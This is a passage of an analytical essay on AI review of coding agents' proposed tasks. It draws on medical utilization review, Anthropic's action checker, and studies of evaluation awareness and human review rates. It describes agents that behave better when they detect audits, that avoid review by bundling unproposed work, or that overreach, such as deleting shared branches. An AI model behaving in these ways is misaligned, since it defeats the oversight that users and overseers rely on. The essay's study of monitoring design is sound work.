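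Anthropic already feeds verdicts back to its coding agent, Claude Code, within a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model checks potentially harmful actions before the agent carries them out. If the checker blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer approach and not to evade the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software refers the matter to a person. Anthropic says the agent usually finds another way. The agent is then responding to a refusal, whereas a deterred agent would never have tried the action. A company could test for deterrence by carrying the reasons into new sessions and counting how often the agent attempts the blocked actions again.

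### Behaving differently under observation

Telling an agent that someone will review its work might change its proposals even if nobody uses the reviewer's verdicts. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among AI agents about whether AI is conscious, varying only the description of observers in the agents' instructions. The variety of the agents' vocabulary rose over a debate by 24 to 25 percent when they were told they were closely monitored, by 22 percent when told that an AI system was monitoring them with no people watching, and by 18 percent when told of an audience of researchers but no monitoring. Vocabulary is a poor measure of an argument's quality, and a proposal under review could also become better written without becoming more useful.

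Research on safety tests comes closer to the question, but its results conflict. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal processing to make them more or less likely to treat a prompt as a test. On one set of prompts, the model QwQ showed awareness of a test 17.7 percent of the time, and the researchers could reduce this to less than 1 percent or raise it to 57.9 percent. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the changes also affected how safely models behaved, but the size and direction of the effect varied.

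*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews later studies with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning about being in a test had little effect on the answers of open-weight models (those that anyone can download). But Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one of these models, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in a safety test, and Schoen and colleagues found that it reduced covert misbehavior.

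Newer models may react more to being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November 2026 post, cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

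If an agent proposes more carefully when it is observed, that does no harm where someone reviews every costly proposal, because the user benefits every time, but it is a problem for spot checks. Medicare's audits deterred unnecessary admissions partly because hospitals could not be sure which ones an auditor would pick. An agent that can recognize the audited cases may propose sensible tasks there and wasteful ones elsewhere. The auditor can reduce this risk by drawing the sample after the agent has made its proposals. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute describes its tests and reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

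### How carefully people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to carry out a single action. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and that 62 percent of users have at some point either switched them off or told the software to stop asking about a common type of command.

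Most of the actions users are asked to approve are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

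The testers were also a poor backup for the checker, catching only six of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5 percent. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for automatic checking, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39 percent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This figure is more relevant because a proposed task is more like a plan than a single command. The figure suggests that people use their judgment when a request is infrequent and describes a whole piece of work, but it does not show that they reject the right plans. Some rejections may also have been only requests for changes.

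People also have limited time to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that asked its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
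|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| At least one AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. For every 100 changes at the start, about 39 got a written comment from a person and 61 did not. By the end there were 310 changes, of which about 65 got a comment and 245 did not, so the number without a comment roughly quadrupled.

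The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. It also provides almost no evidence of whether the company needed the changes, because developers have little reason to reverse an unnecessary change that works.

AI reviews could help these reviewers, but only if people act on them. At AAAI-26, an AI research conference that added AI reviews to its human ones, 53.9 percent of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that only 13.8 percent said the AI review had changed how they judged or understood the paper.

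### What a review costs

An AI review costs far less than a medical one. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a reviewer that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs $1.80. A prior authorization request for a drug costs about $22 to handle, and the decision can take days. But an agent can make many proposals in a day, and each false rejection means the user doesn't get work they wanted.

Let q be the share of proposals that are unwanted, s the share of those that the reviewer stops, and f the share of wanted proposals that it wrongly stops. If W is what an unwanted task would cost the user, L is what the user loses when a wanted task does not happen, and k is the price of the review, then:

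average gain per review = qsW − (1 − q)fL − k

The table uses the invented rates from earlier: q = 20%, s = 70% and f = 10%. It assumes that losing a wanted task is as bad for the user as paying for an unwanted one.

| | Small task | Large task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one mistake, in either direction (W and L) | $24 | $2,400 |
| Price of the review (k) | $1.80 | $18 |
| Average saving on unwanted work | $3.36 | $336 |
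| Average loss from false rejections | $1.92 | $192 |
| Average gain per review | −$0.36 | $126 |

Reviewing the small task loses money even though the review is cheap and the reviewer is fairly good. Reviewing the large task is worthwhile, but the gain falls from $126 to $30 if the reviewer catches only half of the unwanted proposals, a rate closer to the results of recent tests on code.

False rejections matter more when the wanted work is very valuable. If losing a large wanted task costs the user $7,200, a reviewer with the power to block tasks loses the user an average of $258 per review. If the user can overrule the reviewer, and does so for three-quarters of the false rejections and a quarter of the correct ones, each review instead gains the user an average of $90, before counting the user's time. Review can therefore be worthwhile even if the user sometimes overrules correct rejections.

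A company can also save money by screening proposals first, as utilization review firms did. Anthropic built its checker this way. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent, measured on only 52 cases. The agent can usually recover from a false block by trying another approach, so Anthropic could favor few false blocks. Wrongly rejecting a whole task would harm the user more than wrongly blocking one action.

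Several AI reviews of the same proposal cost little, but they may repeat each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for human reviewers.

### A design that a company could test

The medical record suggests a form of review with these rules:

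1. The reviewer checks only tasks that are expensive or hard to undo, plus a small random sample of the rest.
2. The reviewer earns the same for either verdict.
3. The user sees the verdict and the reasons, and can overrule it.
4. The company logs every verdict, every time a user overrules one, and what happened afterwards.

Paying reviewers the same fee whether they approve or deny a request avoids the incentive that WISeR gives its contractors to deny. If the reviewer is an AI, its developer would also have to avoid training that rewards one verdict more than the other. A fixed fee still leaves reviewers some incentive to approve, because a customer who dislikes rejections can switch to a more lenient reviewer.

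Anthropic's tests give a reason to withhold the agent's argument from the reviewer. A reviewer that read only the user's messages and the agent's actions did better on overreaching actions than one that also read the agent's messages and tool outputs. A reviewer that read only the actions let the fewest dangerous ones through, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The log of overruled verdicts can't show the reviewer's error rate, just as successful appeals don't show an insurer's. Independent experts would still have to judge a random sample of proposals, using a statement of the user's goals recorded before the agent made each proposal.

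To measure deterrence, the company could run a trial with three groups. In the first, the company truthfully tells the agent in its instructions that nobody will review its proposals. In the second, it tells the agent that a reviewer will check its proposals, but they all go straight to the user. In the third, the agent gets the same instructions as in the second, and a reviewer does check its proposals. Users would agree beforehand to take part without knowing their group. The table gives invented results for the same set of requests in each group.

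| Tasks carried out | No review | Sham review | Real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Unwanted | 20 | 15 | 6 |

Here the expectation of review prevents five unwanted tasks and two wanted ones, and the verdicts prevent another nine unwanted and four wanted. Comparing only real and sham review, as the New York health plan did, would miss the effect of expecting review.

This experiment would be easier to run on AI than on doctors, because researchers can give identical requests and files to a fresh copy of the agent in each group. A surgeon who saw the same patient three times would remember the earlier visits. By the standard formula, the trial would still need about 900 proposals per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of unwanted proposals from 20 to 15 percent. Giving every group the same requests could reduce that number. Two of the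 groups have no real review, so the trial should use copies of the company's systems, where a bad task can do no lasting damage.

### Objections to the design

An agent could avoid review, even unintentionally, by doing extra work without proposing it. It could treat a rewrite as part of the repair the user requested, much as a doctor could call a case an emergency to avoid a second opinion. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that a user asked to "clean up old branches" (old versions of code) and that tried to delete shared copies the user may have wanted to keep. The trial should compare the total cost and extent of the work in each group, because the number of proposals could fall while the bill stayed the same.

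Letting the user overrule the reviewer may also make little difference. The people who approve 97 percent of an agent's requests may accept a reviewer's verdicts just as readily. If they do, the reviewer in effect decides what work gets done, and its false rejections do as much harm as if it could block tasks. Reviewing only large tasks should help, because people scrutinize plans more than commands. The company could test whether users defer to the reviewer by showing them a few deliberately wrong verdicts during the trial and counting how many they overrule.

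The company also has to decide whether to train the agent on the reviewer's verdicts. If it doesn't, the agent may keep making the same bad proposals, and the company pays to reject them every time. But training may teach the agent which errors the reviewer misses. The company can train on one reviewer's reasons and have different people judge the results, though this helps only if those people notice what the reviewer missed.

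The hardest objection to answer is that the reviewer may come to shape what the user wants, because it has to interpret the user's wishes to judge whether a task serves them. For example, Anthropic's checker treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the repair. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Even a narrow safety check therefore depends on guesses about what the user meant.

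A reviewer of proposed tasks would have more influence, because it would also tell the user why a task is or isn't worth doing. A manager who reads a hundred explanations of why rewrites waste money may stop asking for rewrites, including ones that would have helped. The manager would then overrule fewer of the reviewer's verdicts, which would make the reviewer look more accurate in the log even if it hadn't improved.

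Advice is meant to have some of this influence. A patient who learns from a second surgeon that an operation rarely helps may reasonably stop wanting it. But it is hard to tell a user who has learned something from one who has adopted the reviewer's preferences, for example for low cost over reliability. Recording the user's goals before each project would help at first, but after a year of reviews those goals might already reflect the reviewer's influence. The company could randomly choose a group of users who never see the reviewer's verdicts, and compare how their goals and other users' goals change. If the two groups' goals diverge, people outside both groups could examine whether the reviewer's arguments justify the change.
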